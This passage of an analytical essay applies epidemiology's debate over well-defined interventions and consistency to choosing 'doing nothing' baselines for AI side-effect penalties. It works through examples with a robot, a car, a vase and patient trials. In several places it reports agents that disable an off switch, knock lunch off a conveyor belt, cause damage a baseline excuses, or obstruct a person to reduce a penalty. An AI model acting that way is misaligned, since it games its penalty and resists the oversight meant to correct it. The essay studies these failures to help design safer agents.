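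| Nobody starts rehydration treatment if diarrhea begins | Survival thanks to the treatment |

Hernán advises continuing like this "until no meaningful vagueness remains". The final question still leaves many details open, such as which hand the drinker holds the cup in and how fast the water leaves the pump. This vagueness isn't meaningful because neither detail affects who dies of cholera. A researcher can stop once the remaining ways of carrying out the treatment all lead to the same outcome.

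Two of the details, the alternative to drinking and what people do afterwards, have little to do with the drinking itself. The designer of a side-effect penalty has to settle the same things by choosing a baseline and, for an inaction rollout, specifying what the agent does in later steps.

Whether a question is still meaningfully vague depends on how the world works, so nobody can tell just by reading it. Many doctors in 1854 believed that cholera spread through foul air, so the choice of pump would have seemed as irrelevant to them as the choice of hand. Hernán can write the final question only because later generations learned what was in the water and how to treat the disease.

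Lundberg adds that social scientists can't avoid some vagueness, because they usually work with categories that lump versions together. "Overwork" might mean any working week above 50 hours, and "completed college" covers every institution and subject. This can make the results misleading. If a degree seems to raise one group's earnings more than another's, the groups may respond differently to the same education, or they may have gone to different colleges.

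### Pearl: the state and the means of producing it

In *Does Obesity Shorten Life?*, the computer scientist Judea Pearl (2018) argues that a potential outcome can be definite even if the treatment's description doesn't specify how the treatment comes about. In his framework, a structural causal model has one equation for each variable, describing how that variable responds to others. The operation do(X = x) replaces the equation for X with X = x and leaves the others unchanged. Solving the new equations gives the outcome Y(x). When X is BMI, the operation removes the equation that linked BMI to diet and exercise, so Y(x) is defined without specifying which of them changed BMI.

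Consistency is then a theorem. If X would have been x anyway, the new equation gives X the value it already had, so every other variable keeps its value too, and Y(x) equals the observed Y. Pearl says that consistency is an assumption only in the potential outcomes framework of Neyman and Rubin. That framework treats "X is x" and "somebody did something to make X equal x" as the same thing, so it needs an extra assumption to keep the other effects of that "something" out of the result.

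To apply this to the three trials, suppose that each unit of BMI adds one percentage point to a person's risk of dying within ten years, and that exercise, diet and smoking would each lower BMI by 5. Exercise also lowers the risk by 3 points by strengthening the heart, smoking raises it by 10 points by damaging the lungs, and diet has no other effect. The total change in risk is −8 points for exercise, −5 for diet and +5 for smoking. Hernán and Taubman would say that these are three answers because the effect of lowering BMI is a vague question. For Pearl, lowering BMI by 5 changes the risk by −5 points in every case, and the other −3 and +10 points are separate effects of exercise and smoking.

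Pearl argues that scientists rely on effects of this kind all the time. Nobody can change the pressure of a gas without changing its volume, temperature or amount, but tire pressure still affects how bumpy a ride is. If an effect is ill defined whenever it depends on how someone brings about the cause, then blood pressure has no well-defined effect on any organ, and doctors should question whether to measure it.

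These effects can also guide decisions. *Does Obesity Shorten Life?* (2015), an earlier version of Pearl's argument published on Causal Analysis in Theory and Practice, gives an example. If one unit of obesity changed life expectancy by 20 years, it would be worth looking hard for a way to reduce it, even one with some harmful effects. If it changed life expectancy by 0.1 years, the search would be a waste of money. Someone who refuses to consider the effect of obesity alone can't tell these cases apart.

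Blood pressure is a weaker example than it looks, because it may well pass Hernán and Taubman's test. Vandenbroucke and colleagues point out that different kinds of drugs lower blood pressure through different mechanisms, and that lowering it is generally beneficial whichever drug a patient takes. If the method of lowering it makes little difference to the outcome, the effect is well defined by Hernán and Taubman's standard.

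Pearl also concedes that BMI is only a rough stand-in for obesity, which scientists should ideally describe using many separate factors. He concedes too that the do-operation gives a single answer only for a given set of factors, which somebody still has to choose. In Lundberg's summary, the structural position is that an effect is vague only if the model is too imprecise, and therefore wrong. On this view the problem lies in the model rather than the question, but it may be just as hard to fix.

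The other concession is that some instructions remain vague even in a structural model. "Paint the wall red or blue" and "exercise for at least half an hour a day" each cover several actions, so they give a range of outcomes unless the researcher makes further assumptions. Pearl's theorem therefore does not help when a treatment could be any of several actions.

### Real causes and endless detail

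Vandenbroucke and colleagues object that Hernán's approach excludes things that are plainly causes. Moving tectonic plates cause earthquakes, heat waves cause deaths and mutations cause drug resistance, although nobody can currently intervene on them. High cholesterol caused heart disease before there were drugs to lower it. If researchers had waited for an intervention before calling it a cause, they would have had less reason to look for one. People can also imagine a specific change they cannot make.

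They also defend evidence that doesn't refer to any intervention. In the 1950s, the statistician Ronald Fisher suggested that an inherited tendency to smoke might go together with an inherited tendency to get lung cancer. Researchers rejected this largely because lung cancer had become much more common within a few decades, far too quickly for a genetic change to explain. Trends over time are weak evidence of causation by themselves, but this one ruled out the main rival explanation without anyone having to specify how smokers might quit.

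Another objection is that an intervention can always be specified further. Hernán and Taubman accept an hour of strenuous exercise a day as a well-defined intervention. Vandenbroucke and colleagues reply that the hour could consist of running, cycling, rugby or boxing, which may have very different effects on mortality. Someone who chooses running must then ask whether sprinting differs from middle-distance running, and then whether sprinting 100 meters differs from sprinting 200. If researchers had to answer all these questions first, they could never study the effects of exercise.

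The demand for detail doesn't have to stop research, because researchers can assume for now that the remaining differences don't matter, just as they assume that they have adjusted for enough factors. But no amount of detail guarantees a single outcome, so exercise and obesity differ only in how vague they are. Hernán and Taubman therefore need a reason to accept the vagueness in exercise but not in obesity.

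### VanderWeele's reply

Tyler VanderWeele, Hernán and two colleagues answered in a letter that Vandenbroucke and colleagues were attacking a straw man. They wrote that interventions have to be well defined, but that people do not have to be able to carry them out.

Broadbent, Vandenbroucke and Pearce (2016), in their *Authors' Reply*, welcomed this but thought it left the main term undefined. They argued that if an intervention doesn't have to be something people can do, it is just an imagined change to a variable. Researchers might as well imagine changing obesity itself, since changing exercise habits can also have more than one outcome. The contrast between a BMI of 35 and a BMI of 25 seemed to them at least as specific as an hour's exercise.

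They also asked what proponents of the approach believe about obesity and race. One possible view is that these aren't causes unless somebody can define an intervention on them. A second is that they are causes, but the theory is dealing with easier cases first. A third is that they are causes the theory can't handle as it stands. Broadbent and colleagues hold the third view and read the letter as taking the second, which is close to it. But they point out that Hernán and Taubman wrote in 2008 that causal effects "cannot be defined, much less computed" without well-defined interventions, which sounds like the first view.

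In 2018, VanderWeele supplied a definition. According to VanderWeele (2018), in the eAppendix for *On well-defined hypothetical interventions in the potential outcomes framework*, setting X to x is a well-defined hypothetical intervention with respect to an outcome Y and a population if, for every individual i, there is a unique value Yₓ(i) such that

X = x, the state of the universe and the laws of nature jointly entail Y = Yₓ(i).

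If chance plays a part, there must be a unique probability distribution instead of a unique value.

This definition doesn't require that humans be able to make the change. A gene's effect can be well defined even if nobody can alter the gene, because it is fairly easy to imagine one genetic variant being different and everything else staying the same. This is harder to imagine for a town's temperature. For it to have been 30 degrees instead of 40, the wind, the air pressure and the temperature in neighboring towns might also have had to be different. Those differences could have happened in several ways, with different effects on the outcome.

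It is often easier to imagine changing a human action while keeping everything else the same, which may be why epidemiologists prefer actions as examples. But actions can be ambiguous too. "Take pill A" doesn't specify whether the patient takes it in the morning or the evening, which could matter for some patients. VanderWeele argues that whether anyone can carry out an intervention affects its usefulness for policy more than it affects whether the causal question is well defined.

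VanderWeele describes this account as roughly equivalent to Pearl's do-operation, but Pearl disagrees about the temperature. The do-operation changes only the temperature and leaves wind, air pressure and neighboring towns as they are, so nothing is ambiguous. They disagree about what else has to change in the imagined world. VanderWeele considers all the ways the change could have come about, whereas Pearl cuts the variable off from its causes.

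A no-op in a gridworld easily meets either standard. The board is the whole world and the simulator's rules are its only laws, so together with the no-op they determine exactly one next state, or one distribution over next states if the rules involve chance. A state of affairs such as "the room is tidy" is more like the temperature, because a room can become tidy in many ways that have different effects on other things.

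VanderWeele's definition also depends on the outcome. Researchers can make an intervention less ambiguous by measuring the outcome more coarsely, for example by recording only whether a patient's blood pressure is above or below 130. The deviation measure plays a similar role in a side-effect penalty. Suppose two descriptions of the baseline differ only in how far a candle has burned down. A measure that records only whether a vase is intact gives the same penalty for both, but a measure that counts every change does not. A designer can therefore use a vaguer baseline if the deviation measure is less sensitive.

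Finally, VanderWeele treats ambiguity as a matter of degree and accepts that researchers will often tolerate some. When a treatment has several versions, an estimate can still be interpreted as a weighted average of their effects, although this interpretation is harder to defend if nobody knows what the versions are.

### Choosing a better variable

In *Well-Defined Interventions and Causal Variable Choice*, Dong (2022) argues that Hernán and Taubman conflate two problems that need different remedies. A trial of total cholesterol, which is mainly the sum of LDL and HDL, illustrates one of these problems. LDL contributes to heart disease and HDL protects against it. One group of patients keeps to a diet that gives them high total cholesterol and another to a diet that gives them a medium level, and the second group is 20% less likely to develop heart disease.

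Researchers can learn little about the effect of total cholesterol from this result. A medium total could come from medium amounts of both LDL and HDL, or from a lot of LDL and very little HDL, which would be much worse for the heart. The problem remains even if the trial has no confounding and no random error. Holding HDL constant doesn't help, because any change in total cholesterol is then just a change in LDL. Researchers have to study LDL and HDL separately instead of total cholesterol.

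The other problem is that an intervention may affect the outcome by some route other than the variable under study. Dong calls such an intervention ham-handed. Exercise is a ham-handed way to study how obesity affects mortality because it also affects mortality in ways other than lowering weight. Dong takes the notion of an ideal intervention from the philosopher James Woodward. An ideal intervention overrides all the other causes of the variable, affects the outcome only through that variable, and is unrelated to other causes of the outcome. Dong calls an intervention well defined if the effect has a definite value under conceivable ideal interventions and if researchers can work out that value from the intervention they actually have.

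Different results from exercise and diet trials may therefore show only that both programs are ham-handed, which researchers may be able to correct for. In the invented example, exercise lowered the risk by 8 points and diet by 5. If other data show that exercise lowers the risk by 3 points even when weight stays the same, subtracting that effect leaves a 5-point reduction for both. Whether obesity itself has a definite effect depends on how fat tissue causes disease, and Dong finds nothing in Hernán and Taubman's paper that answers that question.

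That largely supports Pearl, but Dong thinks Pearl is too ready to treat race like a biological trait. People disagree about what race is, so they also disagree about what an ideal intervention on it would change. The intervention might change someone's genes, upbringing or ancestry, which could have quite different effects, and equations can't determine which one the researcher means. A commentary on the same debate, *The formal approach to quantitative causal inference in epidemiology*, suggests that racism is often the better variable, because hypothetical interventions on it do not have this problem.

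Dong does not conclude that researchers should always use the most specific variable. Obesity is easier to monitor than diet and exercise, and it may be more useful for predicting a country's death rate over several decades.

### The assumption in practice

In *Inconsistent consistency*, Eisenberg-Guyot, Kezios and colleagues (2025) evaluate the consistency assumption in applied epidemiology, where, as their title suggests, researchers do not all treat it alike. Some insist on it. For example, *Treatment effect estimation by comparing observed and predicted outcomes* (2026) applies it to every realistic way of delivering a treatment, including the choice of clinician and equipment.

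Other papers report that their own treatment does not fully meet the assumption of a well-defined intervention, but estimate its effect anyway. *Target trial emulation shows that supported causal effects of religious attendance* (2026) averages over different traditions, congregation sizes and ritual styles. It acknowledges that this strains the assumption and makes the results harder to interpret, even if they are unbiased. *Estimating the causal effects of income on health* (2024) suggests that probably no exposure meets the assumption in the strictest sense. It recommends stating which kinds of income and income change an estimate covers, since they may affect health in different ways.

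A third response is to limit where the assumption applies. *Toward New Directions in Human Biology* (2025) requires it only for estimates of what would happen under a specific manipulation. According to *Causal mediation approaches for understanding pathways to inequalities and policy entry points* (2025), the assumption fails for socioeconomic status, but researchers who study inequality often do not intend to change people's status. They may want to know, for example, how much a policy on something else would narrow the gap.

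Donna Spiegelman went further at the 2026 American Causal Inference Conference, dismissing Rubin's assumption as mostly unnecessary. The statistician Andrew Gelman agreed with much of this in *Epidemiologist Donna Spiegelman sez*, which divides the assumption into two parts, no spillover and deterministic potential outcomes. Neither part seems essential, because researchers can now model spillover directly and real outcomes involve chance. Gelman was less sure of Spiegelman's claim that adjusting for pre-treatment characteristics usually makes little difference. That may be true in the medical studies Spiegelman has worked on, but Gelman expects adjustment to matter more in social science.

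This leaves out hidden versions of treatment, as one commenter pointed out. Suppose Zeus has a 90% chance of surviving a transplant if Asclepios operates and a 60% chance if Hygieia does. His survival is a matter of chance either way, but "his chance of surviving a transplant" still has two values. When outcomes involve chance, the appropriate condition, given by Lundberg, is that every version must lead to the same probability distribution. This is easier to satisfy than requiring every version to lead to exactly the same outcome, but the two surgeons don't meet it. Spiegelman's argument, as Gelman presents it, is therefore a good reason to drop determinism, but it doesn't justify ignoring versions of treatment.

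Another commenter raised a similar problem with positivity. When some kinds of people never receive a treatment, a statistical model can still produce an estimate for them, but only by assuming that they would respond like other people.

### Three different charges

People who call an effect "ill defined" may mean that it has no single value, that nobody can estimate it, or that it doesn't help in deciding what to do. Hernán and Taubman move from the first claim to the second when they write of effects that nobody can define, "much less" compute. Elsewhere, Hernán moves from the first to the third, arguing that an estimate of an ill-defined effect will be useless to scientists and policymakers. Each claim can be true when the others are false, and each problem has a different remedy.

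An effect has no meaning if even someone who knew every fact and every law of nature couldn't give it a single value. The effect of total cholesterol on heart disease is the clearest example here. More data won't help, so the researcher has to ask a different question. A baseline defined as "the state that would have followed if the agent had been careful" has the same fault if the designer hasn't said which careful action to assume.

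An effect can be well defined and still be impossible to estimate. This may be true of obesity, if fat tissue has a consistent effect on mortality but every available way of losing weight also has other effects. Better data or a cleverer study might solve this problem, but a more exact definition would not. Similarly, there may be a definite answer to how an office would look today if an agent had not started work there a year ago, but nobody has a simulator that could find it.

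Whether an effect can guide action depends on the decision. A health minister can't use the effect of obesity to choose between paying for exercise classes and cooking lessons, but can use the three trials. As Pearl argues, though, the effect of obesity does help a funding agency decide whether weight-loss research is worthwhile. Choosing a baseline is also a decision about action, because the agent will optimize against it. In the Sushi environment, the designer knew the exact starting state, but using it as the baseline still gave the agent a reason to knock a person's lunch off the conveyor belt.

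## The different things that "doing nothing" can mean

A robot can do nothing with its motors on, with its power off or without ever leaving the factory. If these lead to different states, "the agent does nothing" has several versions as a baseline, just as "a BMI of 20" did as Hernán and Taubman's treatment. The baseline sounds more definite because it describes behavior instead of a condition that people can reach in several ways.

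### Versions of inaction

Researchers on side effects use or imply at least five.

| Version | The agent | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| Never deployed | Was never there | Carry on as they would have without it |
| No-op | Is there and takes an action that stands for doing nothing | React to its presence |
| Power cut | Stops working, and so does anything that depends on its power | May notice and respond |
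| Holding position | Keeps its motors on and stays still | Work around it |
| A person taking over | Gives up control | Somebody does the job instead |

Armstrong and Levinstein propose a baseline in which the start signal fails and the AI never runs. They want the signal to get through almost every time, since designers build an AI in order to use it, but even a tiny chance of failure satisfies the condition epidemiologists call positivity.

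It is unclear what people would do if the AI failed to start. Armstrong and Levinstein acknowledge in a footnote that the designers would probably doubt their estimate of the odds and try again. The baseline world would then contain a working AI, perhaps a few minutes late. They suggest making the AI disregard later attempts, but leave the details for another time. The "never deployed" baseline therefore needs an extra condition, much as the question "Does drinking water kill?" needed one about rehydration.

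An AI can also influence its surroundings just by being there, as Lindner and colleagues note, so a world in which it does nothing may differ from one in which nobody deployed it. A customer who sees an idle robot behind the counter may wait for it instead of calling a clerk. Armstrong and Levinstein suggest sealing the AI in a box so that nobody can see whether it is running. The box is meant to make the two worlds alike except for the effects of the AI's decisions, though such boxes are usually used to contain an AI.

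*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* models this difference with one rule for how the world changes without an agent and another for each of the agent's actions. Its example is a 48-by-48 grid in which the reward is highest near one location, and people's past efforts have already brought the state fairly close to it. Without an agent, people keep moving the state closer, by one square in 80% of time steps. With an agent, the agent's actions move the state instead, and one of those actions is to stay. The total discounted reward without an agent is about 7.8, of which 4.1 comes from the quality of the starting state and 3.7 from later improvements. An agent that always stayed put would therefore get 4.1, just over half of what people would have had without it. The example is extreme, but people do sometimes stop doing a job once a machine is supposed to be doing it.

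Krakovna and colleagues defined the no-op in 2019 as having the same effect as switching the agent off for one step. In the gridworlds of their 2020 paper, they describe it as staying put. The two are the same in a gridworld, because an agent that is switched off stays on its square. Elsewhere they can be very different. A drone needs power to hover in place, so switching it off makes it fall. In the 2020 paper, they acknowledge that switching off is hard to represent as a policy when the environment has no built-in no-op, and they leave the choice of default policy to future work.

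Even in gridworlds, "switched off" can mean more than one thing. In the off-switch test, being switched off ended the episode, and agents with the inaction baseline disabled the switch only when the penalty ignored gains. Krakovna and colleagues mention in passing that this pattern does not hold in another gridworld, where a switched-off agent gets stuck on the board and the episode continues. Both are reasonable ways to program an off switch, but a designer who tested only one could draw the wrong conclusion about the penalty.

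The last version, in which a person takes over, is implicit in an example from Lindner and colleagues where an agent takes control of a moving car from a human driver. If the agent had never acted, the driver would presumably have kept driving. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* also describes a 2021 proposal by Vanessa Kosoy for agents that can hand any decision to a human. Its baseline is how well an agent would do if it handed over every decision. This version can be divided further, because the result depends on whether the human is skilled, tired or looking at a phone.

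### Inside a simulator and outside it

None of this affects the gridworld experiments. In a gridworld, the no-op is a few lines of code, and the program runs the same lines whether it is computing the baseline or the agent has taken the no-op. The outcome computed for the baseline therefore always matches the outcome that would occur, so consistency holds by construction. This fits Pearl's view that consistency is a theorem about models, since a simulator is a model with every equation written down. Krakovna and colleagues computed their 2019 baselines with a perfect model of the no-op, so vagueness about inaction cannot explain any of the failures they found.

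However, the guarantee covers only the simulated no-op. The programmer chose a version of it by writing the code, and another programmer could have chosen differently, as the two off switches show. Outside the simulator, the no-op has to correspond to some event in the world. If a robot arm receives no new command, it may hold its position, continue its last movement or go limp, depending on how an engineer set up the controller. Tong and colleagues write inaction as the symbol ∅, which is enough for a gridworld but doesn't specify which of these behaviors counts as inaction for the arm.

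"Doing nothing" is also ambiguous for software agents. Suppose an agent that handles refund requests does nothing about one. The request might stay in the queue, expire after 30 days or go to a clerk, and only in the last case might the customer get the money. If the baseline is expiry, a wrongful refusal looks harmless, because the customer would have received nothing anyway. If the baseline is review by a clerk, the same refusal may cost the customer a refund.

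*Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) has the parties agree on what "doing nothing" means. To price the risks of an agent's actions, it compares each one with a null action or a "contractually identified no-op". An action has a side effect if it changes the probabilities of what happens next to at least one item on an agreed list, and the agent cannot freely and immediately reverse the change within agreed limits of time and cost. The list can include financial ledgers, databases and messages to third parties. The contract makes the baseline definite, but the parties could still agree on a bad one.

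### The winding road

Krakovna and colleagues give an example of a definite but bad baseline. An agent is driving a car along a winding road, where a no-op at any moment would result in a crash. If the agent drives carelessly and spills coffee in the car, it receives no penalty, because the coffee would have spilled in the crash too.

Suppose a crash counts as 100 units of damage and spilled coffee as 1. The table shows the penalty, with a weight of 1, first when only damage beyond the baseline counts and then when any difference from the baseline counts.

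| What "doing nothing" means | Baseline damage | Careful driving, losses only | Spilling coffee, losses only | Careful driving, all changes | Spilling coffee, all changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Releasing the controls, losing power or holding the wheel still | 100 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 99 |
| A competent person driving | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

If the penalty counts all changes and inaction means a crash, spilling the coffee lowers the penalty, because it makes the car slightly more like the wreck that inaction would produce. Crashing the car would lower it to zero.

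The three versions of inaction in the first row all lead to a crash, so the choice between them does not change the penalty. The effect is therefore well defined by Hernán and Taubman's standard, and describing more exactly how the car leaves the road would not help. The choice between the two rows does matter, because "doing nothing" could mean either a crash or a safe journey. A separate problem is that the reading closest to the usual definition of a no-op is well defined but useless as a baseline.

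Lindner and colleagues find the same problem in any task that requires continuous control, such as driving. It is worst for the stepwise baseline, in which the agent lets go of the wheel while the car is moving. Plain inaction does better if the car was parked when the agent started, but not if the agent took over on the highway, where inaction means that nobody takes the wheel. They conclude that a baseline should represent a safe policy.

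That conflicts with the purpose Krakovna and colleagues gave the baseline in 2020. They argue that bad outcomes of the default course of action do not count as the agent's side effects because the agent does not cause them. This is convincing in the sushi restaurant, where the person would eat the sushi with or without a robot, but much less convincing on the road. The agent has accepted control of the car, so if it lets go and the car crashes, most people would say the agent caused the crash. Whether an outcome of inaction is the agent's doing seems to depend on what the agent was responsible for, which a no-op does not specify.

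### The algebra of versions

VanderWeele and Hernan write Y(a, k) for a unit's outcome under version k of treatment a, which separates what people do from how they do it. If the version makes no difference to the outcome, they say that treatment-variation irrelevance holds. When it fails, a weaker form of consistency can still hold, in which the observed outcome of a unit that received version k of treatment a equals Y(a, k).

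They then define K(a) as the version that a unit would have received if it had received treatment a. For a patient who didn't have surgery, K(surgery) might be the surgeon who would have been on duty. This makes it possible to write

Y(a) = Y(a, K(a))

even when versions matter. The potential outcome is definite again because the world, rather than the researcher, picks the version. The overall effect of treatment 1 compared with treatment 0 is

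E[Y(1, K(1))] − E[Y(0, K(0))]

where E is the average over all units. VanderWeele and Hernan prove that an ordinary estimate, which ignores versions completely, equals this quantity under certain conditions. Researchers don't need to know which version anybody received.

Suppose a warehouse has records of 100 occasions when a robot did nothing while holding a crate. On 80 of them it froze and the crate was fine. On the other 20 it lost power and dropped the crate, causing 10 units of damage each time. The average damage from inaction is therefore 2 units. In a warehouse with a less reliable power supply, where half of the occasions are power cuts, the average is 5. Both averages are correct, but each depends on how often that warehouse loses power. This is why Lundberg warns that an effect may not carry over to a new setting if the mix of versions of inaction changes, and suggests measuring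 the versions.

The main condition is that researchers must adjust for anything that influences both the treatment and its version, even if it has no other influence on the outcome. VanderWeele and Hernan's example is a health plan that affects whether a patient has surgery and who performs it. In the warehouse, a low battery might make operators more likely to leave a robot idle and also make an idle robot more likely to lose power. Without adjustment, the records of idle robots would contain too many low batteries, and the average would exaggerate the damage from inaction. Positivity must also hold for these factors, so the records must include both idle and active robots at each battery level. A randomized experiment doesn't need this adjustment, because nothing influences both the assignment and the version.

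VanderWeele and Hernan point out that, even when the average is correct, the claim that "treatment is on average better than control" is always relative to how people currently assign versions of each. Some version of the control might be better than every version of the treatment but too rare to show up in the average.

They illustrate a related difficulty with data on 229 older adults. They classed people as lonely if they scored above 35 on a scale from 20 to 80, and estimated that being lonely raised later depressive symptoms by 2.44 points on a 60-point scale (95% confidence interval 0.03 to 4.85). If the study adjusted for everything relevant, this estimates the result of a trial that nobody could run, in which one group is given loneliness scores drawn at random from those of lonely people and the other group is given scores drawn from everyone else's. A label such as "idle" in a robot's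 records could be just as hard to turn into an instruction if it covers everything from planned pauses to broken motors.

For a side-effect penalty, the multiple versions are in the control condition, which is less convenient than having them in the treatment. In VanderWeele and Hernan's surgery example, the treatment has three versions, one for each surgeon, and the control condition may have only one. If so, researchers can estimate the effect on the people who were treated without any data on what influences both treatment and version. With a side-effect penalty, the agent has carried out its action, so there is no doubt about the version or the resulting state, but nobody observes the control condition, where all the hidden versions are.

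### What "no treatment" means in medicine

Some epidemiologists assume that only treatment has multiple versions. *Estimating conditional survival benefit for the allocation of scarce resources*, which deals with liver transplants, accounts for differences in the quality of donated livers but assumes that going without a transplant doesn't vary. That assumption may be close enough to true when the outcome is death from liver failure, although patients without a transplant still receive other care of varying quality.

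The assumption holds less well in trials of psychotherapy. Cuijpers, Miguel and colleagues (2024), in *The overestimation of the effect sizes of psychotherapies for depression*, combined 333 randomized trials with 41,480 participants in total. Some trials put the control group on a waiting list for therapy, and others gave it usual care. Therapy beat the waiting list by 0.95 standard deviations but usual care by only 0.63. The control groups seem to account for most of this gap. Patients receiving usual care improved by 0.64 standard deviations during a trial and patients on waiting lists by 0.37, while there was little sign of a difference between the therapy groups in the two kinds of trial.

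Trials with waiting lists also differed in other ways, such as how they recruited patients, but the gap remained after the researchers adjusted for this. A more serious objection is that usual care can include real treatment, so part of the gap is the benefit of that treatment. Even so, a reader who saw only "therapy versus control" would not know which of two quite different effects the number was for.

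Being told to wait may itself change what people do. According to *Effects of a waiting list control design on alcohol consumption*, the plan for a trial on this question, a waiting list works by "altering the nature of Y0", the outcome without treatment. In one earlier trial of help with quitting smoking, some people in the control group disliked having to wait and decided to quit later. Like the customer who waits for the idle robot, they put off acting because they expected help.

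A no-treatment control group also changes what patients do. *Methods for pragmatic randomized clinical trials of pain therapies* distinguishes waiting lists from true no-treatment groups, in which patients know that the trial will not treat them. Researchers monitor these patients and forbid them to use other common treatments, whereas a patient outside the trial would probably have taken a painkiller. Putting patients in such a group is like deploying an agent that stays still and blocks the way. Never deploying the agent is closer to leaving patients out of the trial.

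Sometimes it hardly matters which version of "doing nothing" a study uses. *Exploring the Moderating Effect of Control Group Type on Intervention Effectiveness* (Caldwell, Palmer and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes six kinds of control group in trials of school programs against anxiety and depression. It reports that many earlier reviews combined several kinds, usually without justifying it. But in its analysis of 48 trials of programs for whole secondary-school classes, depression scores with a waiting list or no intervention were within 0.06 standard deviations of those with ordinary lessons, and the data were compatible with no difference. Most of these pupils were not depressed to begin with, so the kind of control group they were in may have made little difference to them. For pupils at higher risk, the estimates were too uncertain to show whether it mattered.

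### A robot holding a crate

A simple example shows how the version of inaction can determine what an agent does. A robot is holding a crate and has to put it down. Placing it roughly is quick and earns 5, but does 4 units of damage. Placing it carefully earns 3 and does no damage. As in the warehouse, inaction does no damage if the robot freezes and 10 units if its power is cut. The penalty counts only damage beyond the baseline, and β is 1, so the robot's total is

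reward − max(damage − baseline damage, 0)

| Version of inaction | Baseline damage | Rough placing | Careful placing | Robot's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freezing | 0 | 5 − 4 = 1 | 3 − 0 = 3 | Careful |
| Power cut | 10 | 5 − 0 = 5 | 3 − 0 = 3 | Rough |

The robot, the crate and the task are the same in both rows. In the second row, the robot puts the crate down roughly because the penalty treats any damage below 10 units as damage that would have happened anyway.

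Now suppose that inaction means a power cut with probability p and freezing otherwise. We could use the average baseline damage, which is 10p. Rough placing is then worth 5 − (4 − 10p) = 1 + 10p if p is at most 0.4, and the full 5 if p is higher. Careful placing is always worth 3, so the robot chooses rough placing when p exceeds 0.2.

The other method is to calculate a penalty for each version and average them. The penalty for rough placing is 4 if the robot would have frozen and 0 if the power would have been cut, so rough placing is worth 5 − 4(1 − p) = 1 + 4p. The robot chooses it only if p exceeds 0.5. If p is 0.3, rough placing is worth 4 by the first method and 2.2 by the second, so the robot chooses it only under the first.

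Both methods would give an epidemiologist the same answer, because an effect is a plain difference, and the average of Y(1) − Y(0) equals the average of Y(1) minus the average of Y(0). But the maximum stops the penalty from falling below zero, so the methods can give different answers here. A power cut would do 6 units more damage than rough placing. Averaging the penalties discards this surplus, while averaging the baselines lets it offset some of the damage in the cases where the robot would have frozen. A designer who took the baseline from the warehouse records would be using the first method, perhaps without realizing that there was another.

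Raising β helps much more if the designer averages the penalties than if the designer averages the baselines. For any β of at least 0.5, the robot chooses rough placing when p exceeds 1 − 0.5/β with averaged penalties, and when p exceeds 0.4 − 0.2/β with averaged baselines. With β at 10, these thresholds are 0.95 and 0.38. No β can raise the second threshold above 0.4, because once p reaches 0.4 the average baseline includes at least as much damage as rough placing does, so rough placing incurs no penalty.

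Counting all changes makes matters worse. With β back at 1, the thresholds fall to 0.1 and 0.25. The robot now incurs a penalty for saving a crate that a power cut would have damaged, and this penalty is larger for careful placing than for rough placing because careful placing saves more of the crate.

An example in the appendix to Krakovna and colleagues' 2020 paper helps decide between the two kinds of averaging. An agent is in a room, and there is a 10% chance that a person will walk in and knock over a vase. The agent shouldn't stop the person, and it shouldn't break the vase itself when nobody else was going to. Krakovna and colleagues therefore want to compare the agent's effects with what would have happened on that particular occasion, rather than with an average over all the possibilities.

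Averaging the baselines would give 0.1 broken vases. If the person then knocks the vase over, the agent incurs a penalty of 0.9, which it could avoid by getting in the person's way. So averaging brings back the incentive to interfere that the inaction baseline was meant to remove. With the specific comparison, whenever the person breaks the vase, it is also broken in the baseline, so the penalty is zero. In a simulator, the designer can make this comparison by running the baseline with the same random seed, the number that fixes all the chance events. Krakovna and colleagues say it is unclear how to do this outside a simulator.

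In the crate example, the specific comparison sets the baseline damage at 10 if the power would have failed this time and at 0 if it would not have. A robot that cannot tell which is true expects the average of the two penalties, so this argument supports the threshold of 0.5 over 0.2.

But the argument works only if p is the chance of a real event. In that case, K(no-op), in VanderWeele and Hernan's notation, exists for this robot on this occasion, even though nobody knows what it is. If the designer hasn't decided whether "inaction" means freezing or a power cut, there is no K(no-op) to be uncertain about. With p at 0.6, the robot would place crates roughly, even in a building where the power never fails, only because its instructions are ambiguous. That designer should choose a version instead of averaging.

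### Making the versions equivalent

Another way to deal with versions is to change what the penalty measures. Treatment-variation irrelevance is relative to the outcome, so a designer can use a vaguer baseline with a less sensitive deviation measure, as in the earlier example of the candle. The versions of inaction don't have to lead to the same state. It is enough that

d(s; Y(no-op, k)) = d(s; Y(no-op, k′))

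for any two versions k and k′ and every state s that the agent might bring about.

This approach fails for the crate. To make freezing and a power cut equivalent, the measure would have to give 0 and 10 units of damage the same score. It would then have to give 4 units that score too, unless it sometimes scored more damage as better. Placing the crate roughly would incur no penalty, and the robot would choose to do so every time. A coarser measure can remove an ambiguity about the baseline without loss only if the versions of doing nothing differ in ways the designer doesn't mind the agent changing.

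Armstrong and Levinstein rely on coarse measurement for a similar reason. Described in full detail, no possible world could occur both with and without the AI, because each world either contains a running AI or doesn't. They therefore describe worlds using millions or billions of varied quantities, such as the air pressure in Dhaka, the brightness of the South Pole at night and the closing figures of the Shanghai stock exchange. If V stands for one combination of values, X for the AI being switched on and ¬X for it staying off, one of the penalties they consider is

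R = max over V of |P(V | X) − P(V | ¬X)|

or the largest change that the AI makes to the probability of any combination. The designer has to choose the quantities with care. The AI's own electricity consumption would give away that it was running, but the consumption of the whole county might not, if the AI's share is small enough to get lost in the noise.

Using probabilities also avoids penalizing an AI for some accidental effects. Armstrong and Levinstein give the example of an AI that makes breakfast for an unpredictable voter on the day of a very close election. The voter has apricots instead of biscuits, votes for Alice instead of Bob, and Alice wins. Armstrong and Levinstein don't want to count this as a high impact, because many small events could have decided the election and nobody could have predicted the result from the breakfast. Different versions of inaction can have accidental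 effects too. People have to walk around a robot standing idle in a corridor, but not around one still at the factory, so over the years the two worlds will differ in countless details. The two versions may still be equivalent in the probabilities of the outcomes that the designer measures, which is the weaker condition that Lundberg gives for cases involving chance.

Lindner and colleagues doubt that designers can rely on coarse measurement. Small differences can grow until they show up in coarse quantities, such as the weather in a particular place. A very capable agent might also predict the consequences of its actions better if it developed its own description of the world, but the designer would then no longer control how coarse that description was.

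## Never acting versus skipping one action

After choosing one version of the no-op, a designer still has to decide how long the imagined inaction lasts. With the inaction baseline it lasts for the whole run, and with the stepwise baseline it begins at the latest step. Epidemiologists face a similar choice when patients take a treatment more than once.

### Treatments and treatment strategies

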